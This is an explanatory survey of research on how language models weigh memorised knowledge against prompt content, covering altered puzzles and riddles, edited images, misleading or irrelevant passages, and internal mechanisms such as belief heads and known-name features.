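| Well-known subject | Towards memory | Odds of following fell by 31 to 40% per log unit of page views, after commitment (Jeripity Venkata) | No frequency effect in Qwen3-14B and 32B; weak evidence for Gemini |
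| Fact that has changed | Away from the passage, often to a third answer | 17 to 19 points fewer persuaded replies than for static facts (Marjanović and colleagues) | No effect of edits on mostly stable PopQA facts |
| Larger model | Towards memory | Rank correlation of 0.53 (Fouilhé and colleagues) | Reversed for company headquarters in Pythia |
| Post-training | Either | Family averages from −12.7 to +20.9 points in memorised answers (Fouilhé and colleagues) | Changes of about 60 points either way for single models and facts |
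| Earlier answer in the conversation, with notice of a disagreement | Towards memory | GPT-5.5 fell from 98.4% to 84.0% following (Jeripity Venkata) | Gemini barely changed |
| Instruction to use own knowledge, with a warning of errors | Towards memory, or to a third answer | Following fell to between 6 and 71% (Jeripity Venkata) | Weakest in DeepSeek and Llama |
| Repeating the false statement | Towards the prompt | 85 to 97% following after two copies, in Pythia (Fouilhé and colleagues) | Tested only in Pythia |
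| Unrelated filler before the question | Either | From −38.8 to +63.8 points in following (Fouilhé and colleagues) | Direction depends on the model and on where the false statement stands |
| Wording of the question | Either | Up to 95 points in memorised answers (Fouilhé and colleagues) | At most 16.4 points in GPT-2 |

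## Why do models sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one asked?

In the conflicts described so far, the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned. A model can also fail without such a contradiction. If a question closely resembles a famous one, the model may give the answer to the famous one, even though the prompt contains everything needed to answer correctly.

### A puzzle with one number changed

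In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles, including one about chameleons on an island, to make them trivial.

| Line of the puzzle | Original | Altered version | Consequence of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 13 purple, 15 yellow, 17 maroon | **15** purple, 15 yellow, 17 maroon | Purple and yellow are now equal |
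| Rule | When two of different colours meet, both take the third colour | Same | A purple and a yellow become two maroons |
| Question | Can they all end up the same colour? | Same | None |
| Answer | No | **Yes** | After 15 such meetings, all 47 are maroon |

The original needs a proof. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts stays the same or changes by 3. For only one colour to remain, the other two counts must both reach zero, which is possible only if their difference was a multiple of 3 at the start. The differences in the original are 2, 2 and 4, so the colours can't all become the same.

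OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered the altered puzzle correctly, but its reasoning was faulty. It reused the original proof, defining a quantity that no meeting can change, and found that this quantity does not rule out an all-maroon island. It then concluded that the outcome was possible without describing any meetings that would produce it. Because such answers are scored as correct, accuracy can understate how much of the old solution a model carries over.

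Even by that count, all ten models did worse on the easy, altered puzzles than on the originals. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the originals and 19.6% of the altered puzzles, o1 solved 86.7% and 59.8%, and its successor o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%. Human annotators found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 answers. Of those 38, 22 were wrong and followed the original solution almost exactly.

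Malek and colleagues tested whether the models failed simply because they could not do the easier reasoning. They took 64 of the altered puzzles and kept the logic but changed the setting. The chameleons became supporters of three football clubs, with equal numbers at two of them. All nine models tested did better on these versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. Resemblance to a famous puzzle therefore caused part of the failure, though o1 still missed 41% of the disguised puzzles. However, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the new wording and may have made it easier for models to follow.

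Malek and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found related effects. Jiang's group changed names and other details in well-known logic problems, including syllogisms, and found that models' answers depended on particular words. McCoy's group found that accuracy depended heavily on how likely a task's wording, input or output was to appear in training text. Unlike Malek and colleagues, neither group set out to make the problems easier, so a drop in accuracy was less surprising.

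### Noticing the condition and then dropping it

A model may answer the familiar version of a question because it misses what was changed, or because it registers the change and then overrides it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They altered 84 problems from two sets of competition-level mathematics, AIME and MATH500, and wrote 80 puzzles based on ten classics. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model changed "permanently" to "temporarily" and calculated the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous version.

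Another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged whether they reflected the stated conditions. If p_k is 1 when they did and 0 when they did not, accuracy among the responses that registered the conditions is

Σ_k p_k · correct_k / Σ_k p_k,

where correct_k is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Jang and colleagues compared models that answer fairly directly with versions trained or set to reason at length first. The table gives percentages for the puzzles, with the direct version before the arrow and the reasoning version after it.

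| Model pair | Registered the conditions | Correct, all responses | Correct, if conditions registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 84.2 → 96.3 | 67.7 → 37.2 | 74.3 → 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off → on | 86.2 → 97.4 | 64.5 → 38.0 | 74.2 → 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 80.0 → 97.3 | 54.0 → 50.6 | 66.2 → 51.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 89.3 → 79.7 | 73.3 → 52.8 | 80.0 → 65.9 |
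| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 94.1 → 94.1 | 65.9 → 65.6 | 70.1 → 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 73.0 → 97.7 | 30.2 → 38.4 | 40.9 → 39.1 |

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B registered the conditions more often but gave far fewer correct answers, so misreading can't explain the drop. But Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such effect, and QwQ-32B gave more correct answers overall than the model it was built on. The 80 puzzles are also variations on only ten, so a model that keeps giving one classic solution can get many of them wrong.

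Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than the others on altered puzzles, which seems to conflict with these results. But they mostly compared different models from different dates. The one close pair in their data fits Jang and colleagues' results. On the 64 altered puzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53% and its Thinking version scored 36%.

To test whether long reasoning contributed to these errors, Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens and made it answer. Accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, while accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. Because the model did better on the altered problems than on the originals under this limit, greater difficulty is unlikely to explain why it failed the altered ones when it had more time. But a fixed limit is a poor remedy because the original problems need longer reasoning.

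The reasoning also appears to drift toward the original solution. Jang and colleagues measured whether each paragraph of reasoning was closer in meaning to the original solution or to the new one. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original grew as the reasoning went on. When that share passed roughly 40%, accuracy fell sharply. This measure can't distinguish a paragraph that uses the original solution from one that mentions it to reject it, so the token limit is the stronger evidence.

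A model can take many valid reasoning steps and still reach a wrong answer. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL* and examined the steps five small open models took to solve them. Between 46% and 51% of the steps were sound, and roughly 25% to 35% drew a wrong conclusion. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the steps, and it agreed with human labels only 71% of the time.

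### When a changed condition looks like a typing error

The famous answer may be a reasonable guess at what the user meant. Someone who types the chameleon puzzle with 15 purple animals instead of 13 may have made a mistake. A helpful reply would answer the question as written and mention that the well-known version has 13. If the reply gave only the answer to the well-known version, the user might not realize that it answered a different question.

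Some changes cannot reasonably be read as typing errors. "Permanently infertile", for example, is not a plausible slip for "temporarily infertile". In another of Jang and colleagues' puzzles, the prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated that statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

To keep the model from assuming a typo, Jang and colleagues added hints that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model had to follow it as written. With three versions of the hint, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, with margins of error of around 7 points. Some of the errors may therefore have come from assuming a typo, but the model still missed more than half of the problems with the best hint. The gain may also have come from the reminder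 to follow the instructions, since the hints combined it with the statement about typing errors.

The wording of a test can create the same ambiguity. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues revised a puzzle whenever a model found a logically valid answer they had not intended. Without this step, researchers could count a defensible interpretation as a failure.

### A dog with five legs

Familiar objects can have the same effect as familiar puzzles. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five models pictures of well-known things with one feature changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

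All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%. When asked directly whether an altered picture showed the normal version, as in "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right 25.11% of the time.

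A model can also replace what is in one part of an image with what the rest of the image leads it to expect, even without learned facts about the object. Vo and colleagues drew grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell broke the pattern. The models had no famous version of these grids to remember, yet they counted the odd cell correctly only 22.44% of the time, and more than half of the wrong counts fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. Some of the errors on logos and flags may have the same cause.

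Two other tests give more direct evidence that the familiar object influences the answer. Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" on the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers to 35.12%. The background may have helped the models recognise the subject, but removing it may also have made the parts easier to count.

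The researchers also tested whether the models failed to detect the extra leg. A probe on the image-processing part of the network recovered the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the information was present at that stage. This is only indirect evidence about the five main models, because their weights are not public and the probe must have used other models. Also, as with BERT and parts of speech, a probe can recover information that the rest of the network does not use.

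On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then declined. But the models chose how long to reason, and harder pictures may have led them to write more, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the decline. When o4-mini could crop and zoom with software tools, its accuracy kept rising with the time spent, though it used the tools for only 29.66% of the questions.

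Image generators can also draw what is familiar instead of what was requested. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew four. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 110 of 302 pictures meant to show an altered count were usable, compared with 120 of 135 meant to show an altered colour. The researchers also rejected ambiguous or poor-quality pictures, so a preference for familiar counts explains at most part of this gap.

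### Have newer models stopped making this error?

Some models have improved a great deal and others have not. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after he arrived.

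Nine models answered each riddle ten times. The table gives the estimated accuracy of six of them, in percent.

| Model | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 61.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 |

Gemini's newer model nearly closed the gap between genuine and altered riddles, while GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the genuine riddles but lowest on the altered ones, below even the smaller Haiku 4.5. Unlike the models, people did better on the altered riddles (80.5% correct) than on the genuine ones (50.5%).

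The altered cowboy riddle still ends with "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick where there is none. The scoring allowed for this by accepting some inventive answers that fitted the new facts, such as that the horse was named after a day. Most people managed to ignore the suggestion.

To test whether memorised riddles were responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds multiplied by 1.43 per standard deviation of similarity) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds multiplied by 0.76). But memorising a riddle does not force a model to repeat its answer, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet their scores on the altered versions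 differed by 61 points.

No model in this experiment used a thinking mode, so the results don't show whether the reasoning failures that Jang and colleagues found have become less common. *BrainBench* (2026) includes some results with thinking on. On its "default assumption hijack" trick questions, average accuracy was 51.7%, and scores ranged from 7% for the much older GPT-4o mini to 87% for Claude Opus in thinking mode. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced violations of stated constraints by 61.6% in GPT-5.2 and 40.0% in Gemini 3 Flash, while factual distortions rose by 6.0% in both. These figures are only indirect evidence of progress, because obeying an explicit constraint is a different task from noticing that a familiar puzzle has changed. All of these tests predate the models released in the second half of 2026.

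### Is there a fast path and a slow path?

The experiments above measure answers and written reasoning, not what happens inside the network. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) propose that many false answers come from competition between two pathways. An associative pathway relies on strong links between words that often occur together, while a contextual pathway computes what the words mean in the prompt. Bhatia and colleagues compare these pathways to the fast, intuitive "System 1" and the slow, deliberate "System 2" of human psychology.

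In one example from Bhatia and colleagues, a user at a concert sees a bass and asks whether it is a fish. The concert makes clear that the bass is an instrument, but OLMo 2 answers yes. In another, the right answer depends on the name Elon Ganor. They say that "Elon" and "tech" activate "Musk" so strongly that the model names the more famous man instead.

Their method combines several existing tools. It finds the parts of the network that matter for an answer, patches internal states to see how the concepts in them change, and links those states to words in the prompt. The result is a map for each layer, in which concepts are points and each link has a weight. From the map they calculate a ratio,

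strength = Σ_{p in C} s_p / Σ_{p in A} s_p,

where s_p is the weight of path p, C is the set of correct contextual paths and A is the set of all active paths. If the link from "bass" to the instrument had a weight of 2 and the link to the fish a weight of 3, to use invented numbers, the ratio would be 2/5, or 0.4. Across models, the average ratio had a correlation of −0.863 with the rate of false answers. Bhatia and colleagues take this as strong evidence that a weak contextual pathway makes a model prone to such errors.

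The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Calculating the ratio requires knowing the right answer, because someone must first decide which paths are correct. The main version of the ratio also comes from the last layer, where the answer is largely formed. A model whose last layer links "bass" to an instrument should be less likely to call it a fish, whatever process produced the link. The ratio may therefore partly measure the result it is meant to explain, and users can't use it to spot errors in answers that nobody has checked.

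A correlation also does not show that there are two circuits. A single group of attention heads that weighs both meanings of "bass" would also give a low ratio when it favours the fish meaning. More capable models may have both higher ratios and fewer false answers for reasons unrelated to competing pathways. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the pathways and call the division a testable hypothesis.

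"Fast" and "slow" are also misleading if taken literally, although Bhatia and colleagues present them only as an analogy. To produce a token, the network runs through its layers once, in a fixed order, so neither pathway can finish early or take extra time. In their account of an error, the correct meaning is ahead at first, and the wrong association, which comes from the "fast" pathway, overtakes it in later layers. For a prompt in which Qwen 3 confused a river with money, the wrong meaning began to compete at layer 15, and the error became final at layer 28.

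A model takes more time when it writes out its reasoning, because it runs the network again for every token. But in experiments by Jang and colleagues, the extra time often led models back to the familiar solution. If written reasoning worked like deliberate human thought, we would expect the opposite.

Bhatia and colleagues also report that their maps explain answers more faithfully than other methods, averaging 0.71 on one benchmark against 0.59 for the best single alternative. Part of that score depends on whether the map's logic leads to the correct conclusion, but when a model has given a false answer, a faithful map should lead to that false answer.

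A causal test would disable the components said to carry the association with fish and check whether the model then recognises the instrument. The same components would also have to matter for other words with two meanings, and disabling them would have to leave the model's use of context intact. Li and colleagues found that the same attention head can support opposite answers in different conflicts, which is a reason to doubt that the two pathways are so separate.

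## Why can irrelevant or false text displace a fact the model knows?

A model can rely too much on what it learned, as when it gives a famous puzzle's answer to an altered version, but it can also be swayed too easily by the text it is given. A model may answer "Warsaw" when asked only for the capital of Poland, then give another answer, or none, when other text comes before the question. That text may be irrelevant, such as a sentence about a car maker, or it may be a document that states a false answer. It may also report a belief, as in "James believes that the capital of Poland is London", which can be true as a statement about James.

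When irrelevant or false text stops a model from giving the right answer, the model may give a false one or say that it doesn't know. Only the false answer can be a confident error, but some published figures do not separate the two responses.

### Text that has nothing to do with the question

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, gave six models multiple-choice questions and kept only the facts that each model got right unaided. They then put one to four unrelated documents before the question. For a question about who wrote *The Program*, for example, the documents described the novelists Anna Todd and Cormac McCarthy. The options were Suzanne Young (the correct answer), Gregg Hurwitz and "unknown". The researchers prompted the model to combine the information with its own knowledge.

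On questions like this one, five of the six models chose "unknown" between 48% and 81% of the time, while OpenAI's o1-preview did so 6% of the time. When the models were told to write out their own knowledge first, the rate fell below 5% for all six, so they could still recall the facts. The format may explain part of the effect, because a passage followed by a question with an "unknown" option looks like a reading test, where "unknown" would be the correct answer.

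Cheng and colleagues give a more alarming figure in the paper's introduction, where they write that models disregard their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases on scientific questions. The figure illustrates a claim about contexts that contradict or complement the model's knowledge as well as irrelevant ones, so it doesn't measure how often irrelevant text suppresses a fact. They also describe o1 as an exception when the text is irrelevant.

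A relevant passage can have a similar effect if it supplies only half of what the question needs. One question asked what is eaten by the animal that shares a roost with *Myotis lucifralis*, an invented bat. Without a passage, Llama-3.1-70B mistook the name for that of a real species, reasoned that bats eat insects and chose a family of moths, which was correct. When given a passage naming the roosting companion as *Myotis nattereri*, another bat, it replied that the text did not give this species' prey and chose "unknown". Across such questions, its share of "unknown" answers rose from 24% without passages to 63% with them. Part of that rise is a loss of good guesses rather than facts, since the model's first answer about the bat relied on a misread name. For o1, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 66% to 46%.

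Newer models can make the opposite error and rely too little on the supplied text. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entry in a shared task on answering scientific questions with citations, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from what they had learned in training when the supplied text was noisy. GPT-5.5 was good at identifying the relevant document, but the details in its answers usually came from elsewhere. The task is too different from the 2024 tests to show that suppression has disappeared, but the result is a reason not to assume that the 2024 rates apply to current models.

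### The right kind of answer from the wrong place

Irrelevant text can also produce a false answer, and that answer tends to be related to the text. Without other text, Llama-3 8B completes "The original language of A Secret was" with "French". After the text "Honda Civic, produced by Honda.", it answers "Japanese", although the prompt doesn't mention Japan or Japanese.

*Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this class-based misgeneralisation. According to the paper, the question first sets a class of answer, here a language. The class determines which feature of a thing is relevant, so the model uses Honda's country rather than the year it was founded. The model then combines the class with that feature. It should combine language with France, the film's country, to get "French", but it uses the car maker's country instead and answers "Japanese".

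Researchers tested the base versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia on 39 types of fact, pairing each of 27,600 queries with about 3,900 unrelated sentences. The added sentence changed 38.3% of Llama-3's answers and 48.0% of Mistral's. Accuracy fell much less, from 47.2% to 43.1% for Llama-3 and from 38.2% to 35.3% for Mistral. The queries were not limited to facts the models knew, so only some of the changed answers replaced a known fact. Llama-3's net loss of about 4 points is the minimum share of answers that went from right to wrong, because any answers the added sentence corrected would offset further losses.

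To find answers caused by the unrelated sentence, they selected words that ranked in the model's top three predictions with the sentence but outside its top ten without it. Annotators examined 500 of these and found that 84.4% belonged to the right class, 81.6% used a recognisable feature of the added sentence, and 71.0% did both.

The logit lens partly supports this order of steps. At the last position, words for the class of answer, such as "languages", rank highest in the lower layers, and specific answers move up from the middle layers onward. In one Llama-3 example, the top word was still "languages" in several layers between 16 and 23, then changed to "English", and became "Japanese" only in the last of the 32 layers.

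Causal tracing gives more direct evidence of how the wrong country becomes the answer. The researchers added noise either to the unrelated sentence's subject and object or to the query's subject, then compared how far restoring each vector brought back the query's answer and the answer from the unrelated sentence. In Llama-3 8B, information about the query's subject began to reach the last position around layer 8, and information from the unrelated sentence around layer 17. Both routes were active whichever answer the model gave, but their relative strength differed between the two cases.

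The team then took 1,000 prompts on which the model had given the unrelated sentence's answer and, in layers 17 and 24 only, let the model attend only to the query. The average probability of the unrelated sentence's answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, and that of the query's answer rose from 8.6% to 14.8%. This switched 465 of the 1,000 answers. The same intervention in two random layers lowered the probability of the unrelated sentence's answer only to 21.0%. Restricting attention to the unrelated sentence on 1,000 prompts where the model had given the query's answer switched 225 answers. The two layers matter, but in more than half of the first set the other layers were enough to preserve the wrong answer.

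Cheng and colleagues describe the routes as two competing circuits. The evidence that the circuits are separate is weaker than the evidence that they compete, because the experiment defines each route by which words received the noise. It also works with whole layers instead of individual attention heads, so the routes may share many components.

Model size made little difference. The top answer came from the unrelated sentence in about 24% of cases for Llama-3 70B and 25% for Llama-3 8B. All of these are base models, and the study does not test whether instruction training reduces the error.

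### A document that states the wrong answer

In May 2024, a search engine advised its users to put glue in pizza sauce, based on a joke in a forum thread (Pham Van and Tran, 2026, *Don't Pick a Winner*). *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how wrong a document can be before a model stops repeating it.

They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then distorted the answers to varying degrees, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically. Miami, for example, became Fort Lauderdale, the invented "Marisole" or "Miameme", respectively.

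The table covers questions that the model had answered correctly without the document when the document was wrong.

| Model | Kept its own answer | Gave the document's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |

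The abstract says that models override their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, but this is true of only two of the six models tested. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the rates also depend on the mix of subtle and absurd errors the researchers chose.

Models followed a document less often the further it strayed from their closed-book answer (the one they gave without the document), and less often when that answer had a higher probability. In the models that reveal token probabilities, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the closed-book answer went with a drop of 1 to 4.5 points in the rate of following the document, depending on the kind of question (slopes of −0.1 to −0.45). Even at the steepest slope, going from almost no probability to near certainty lowers the rate by only 45 points, so a strong prior belief offers limited protection against false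 text.

A model that rejects a wrong document can still give a wrong answer. The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, according to the reference used in the test. GPT-4o said 20 mg without a document. It accepted a document that said 45 mg, but when the document said 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg.

#### The same test on later models

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) ran a comparable test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the false passages were fluent news-style accounts rather than documents with one value replaced. Five models answered 1,827 questions about events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the models' training data ended. A separate run without a passage showed which answers each model knew.

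The baseline prompt let a model use both sources and told it to resolve any conflict by giving the answer it believed correct. A second prompt, called Verify, told it to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or abstain. Under Verify, the share of replies that gave the planted answer rose from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini.

Those totals include questions that the models could not answer alone. On the questions they could answer, the increase was larger, at 37.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 60.4 for o4-mini. Even if the models gave the planted false answer to every question they could not answer alone, the totals imply that under Verify, GPT-5.1 also gave it on at least two-thirds of the questions it could answer, and o4-mini on more than three-quarters.

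The same prompt made the models reject good evidence. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained. One question asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in April 2021. Under Verify, o4-mini abstained when the passage correctly named the America First Caucus but accepted a passage that incorrectly named a "Freedom First Caucus".

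The displacement seems to come from the instruction about which source has priority, and probably not from the checking. On 902 questions about later events, telling models to put the passage first without checking it raised the share of planted answers, and switching from that prompt to Verify lowered the share in all five models tested. This inference is tentative because the models knew few of the answers in that set. The models had still retained the facts, since a prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge brought back 82.5 to 98.9% of the answers that Verify had displaced.

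One weakness is that Gemini-3-Flash both wrote the passages and graded the replies. A second grader, GPT-5.1, agreed with it on 92.0% of a sample of 200.

False context can also make a model abstain more often than answer wrongly. Pham Van and Tran gave models lists of facts from a knowledge graph in which the entry leading to the answer was false. On questions the models could answer without these lists, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%. But Llama gave a wrong answer in only 19.9% of these cases and abstained in most of the others, so counting every lost answer as an accepted falsehood would overstate its errors more than threefold.

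### What is true and what James believes

A prompt can contain a false statement without asserting it. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, tested this with three kinds of question.

| Label in the study | What the prompt states first | What the model has to complete | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Nothing | Where the 2026 World Cup final is held | New Jersey |
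| Personal belief | James believes that Los Angeles is the venue | Where the final is held "in reality" | New Jersey |
| Attributed belief | James believes that Los Angeles is the venue | Where James thinks the final is held | Los Angeles |

"Personal belief" is a confusing label because it refers to the model's own answer about the world, not to what James believes. The question tests whether the model still gives the fact after reading that someone thinks otherwise. A model with public weights is counted as right if it gives the correct ending a higher probability than the alternative. The closed models answered multiple-choice questions about facts they had already got right, so the results for the two groups are not directly comparable.

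| Model | World knowledge | Personal belief | Attributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.925 | 0.786 | 0.833 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.794 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.693 |

James's mistake almost never displaced the fact in the three closed models. When asked what James thinks, however, they often gave the true location, so the learned fact displaced a correct reading of the text.

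#### Belief heads

Mechanist is also the name of the AI system that designed and ran these experiments, with people setting the goals. It searched for attention heads that affected answers to one kind of belief question but had little effect on plain factual recall. In Pythia-1B, setting the output of one head in layer 4 to zero lowered accuracy on questions about James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on questions about reality was still 0.71. Removing three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 lowered accuracy on reality from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on James's belief to 1.00. Removing random heads had little effect.

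Without those three heads, the model gave the answer stated in the prompt to nearly every question, regardless of its kind. The heads thus promote the learned fact over the one in the prompt, as memory heads do in ordinary conflicts, and the result doesn't require a special mechanism for beliefs. The head in layer 4 is harder to explain as simple copying. If it only copied "Los Angeles", removing it should have made the model answer "New Jersey" more often when asked about reality, but it did not.

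Wang and colleagues present this as a theory of how models handle belief, but the division is less clear in larger models. Keeping to the fact depended on a set of 25 heads in Pythia-2.8B and nine in Qwen2.5-3B. They also trained a probe to recognise the kind of question and strengthened the matching heads, which raised accuracy by 15.3 points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. These gains are weak support for the theory, because the largest came in Pythia-410M, where they could not locate the heads cleanly.

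#### When the user holds the false belief

One of the study's templates replaces "James believes" with "I believe", so the false claim comes from the person asking. The published scores combine this template with two about other people, but Pythia-2.8B made so few errors that we can still work out a minimum score for the first-person prompts. Its score of 0.994 over 681 prompts means about four errors. Even if all four were among the 227 first-person prompts, the model preferred the fact in about 98% of them. Pythia-1B made many more errors, so its combined score doesn't support the same conclusion.

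This test is mild because the words "In reality" separate the question from the claim, and nobody disputes the model's answer. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, a message did contradict the model's earlier answer, but it cited a new source instead of giving the user's own opinion. Neither design isolates sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a claim because the user made it.

### When the text should win

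A model is often right to give up a remembered answer for one in a supplied document. A passage about the 2026 World Cup final may be newer than the training data, and a model that relied only on memory would still name Argentina as the champion. In *ClashEval*, when the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the six models adopted the document's answer 79 to 90% of the time. A model that ignored every document would never adopt a false answer from one, but it would also miss all of these corrections.

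Pham Van and Tran write the choice as a sum. Suppose the context and the model give different answers, and E is whatever evidence is available about the two. Then

log [ P(context right | E) / P(model right | E) ] = log (ρ_c / ρ_m) + log [ P(E | context right) / P(E | model right) ],

where ρ_c and ρ_m are the shares of such conflicts in which the context and the model turn out to be right. The first term depends on the setting. It is high for a well-kept archive and lower for a collection to which attackers can add pages. The second depends on the case.

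Suppose, with invented numbers, that the document is right in 60% of conflicts, the model in 30% and neither in 10%. The odds start at 2 to 1 for the document. If the document is dated after the training data end, and such a date is five times as common when the document is right as when the model is, the odds become 10 to 1. Suppose instead that the question asks for the capital of Poland, the document says London, and the model answers Warsaw however the question is phrased. That consistency might be a hundred times as common when the model is right as when the document is, which would change the odds from 2 to 1 for London to 50 to 1 for Warsaw.

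Both answers can be wrong, so favorable odds of one over the other do not always justify answering. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when the more likely answer has a probability above one half.

Lai and Huang also asked about events after the models' training data ended. Without a passage, the models answered only 1.3 to 10.0% of these questions correctly. Under the baseline prompt, true passages raised accuracy to between 72 and 87%, while false ones led the models to give the planted answer 72 to 94% of the time. When a model's weights contain almost nothing to check a passage against, a model that accepts true passages will also accept plausible false ones, unless something about the source reveals that they are false.

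The size of the disagreement between a model and its context does not show which is right. Pham Van and Tran measured how far a wrong context moved Llama's distribution over the next token, on a scale where zero means no change. The average was 0.375 when the model's own answer was correct and 0.367 when it was not. The implausibility of a claim is better evidence that the context is wrong, since a tenfold overdose is more likely to be an error in the document than a correction to the model. However, implausibility helps only with gross errors, and GPT-4o did not reject the 45 mg dose of olanzapine.

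## Why can a familiar name lead to a confident false answer?

A model can make a confident error even when nothing in the prompt misleads it. It may recognise a name, such as Marie Curie's, but not recall the fact a user asks for, such as the street where she lived as a child. The best reply would then be "I don't know". Several experiments suggest that recognising the name makes this reply less likely, because the signal for a familiar name helps to switch off refusal. Refusal here means declining to answer for lack of information, not because a request is harmful.

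### Finding a signal for known names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models complete sentences about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

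They then used sparse autoencoders to list which features were active at the last token of each name. For every feature they calculated a separation score,

s_known = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active),

and the reverse difference for unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones, to use invented numbers, would have a score of 0.85 for known names. To find features that worked for all four types, they took each feature's lowest score across the types and chose the feature for which this was highest. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers.

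In the smaller model, the known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-name feature was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, unknown-name features were active more often and known-name features less often.

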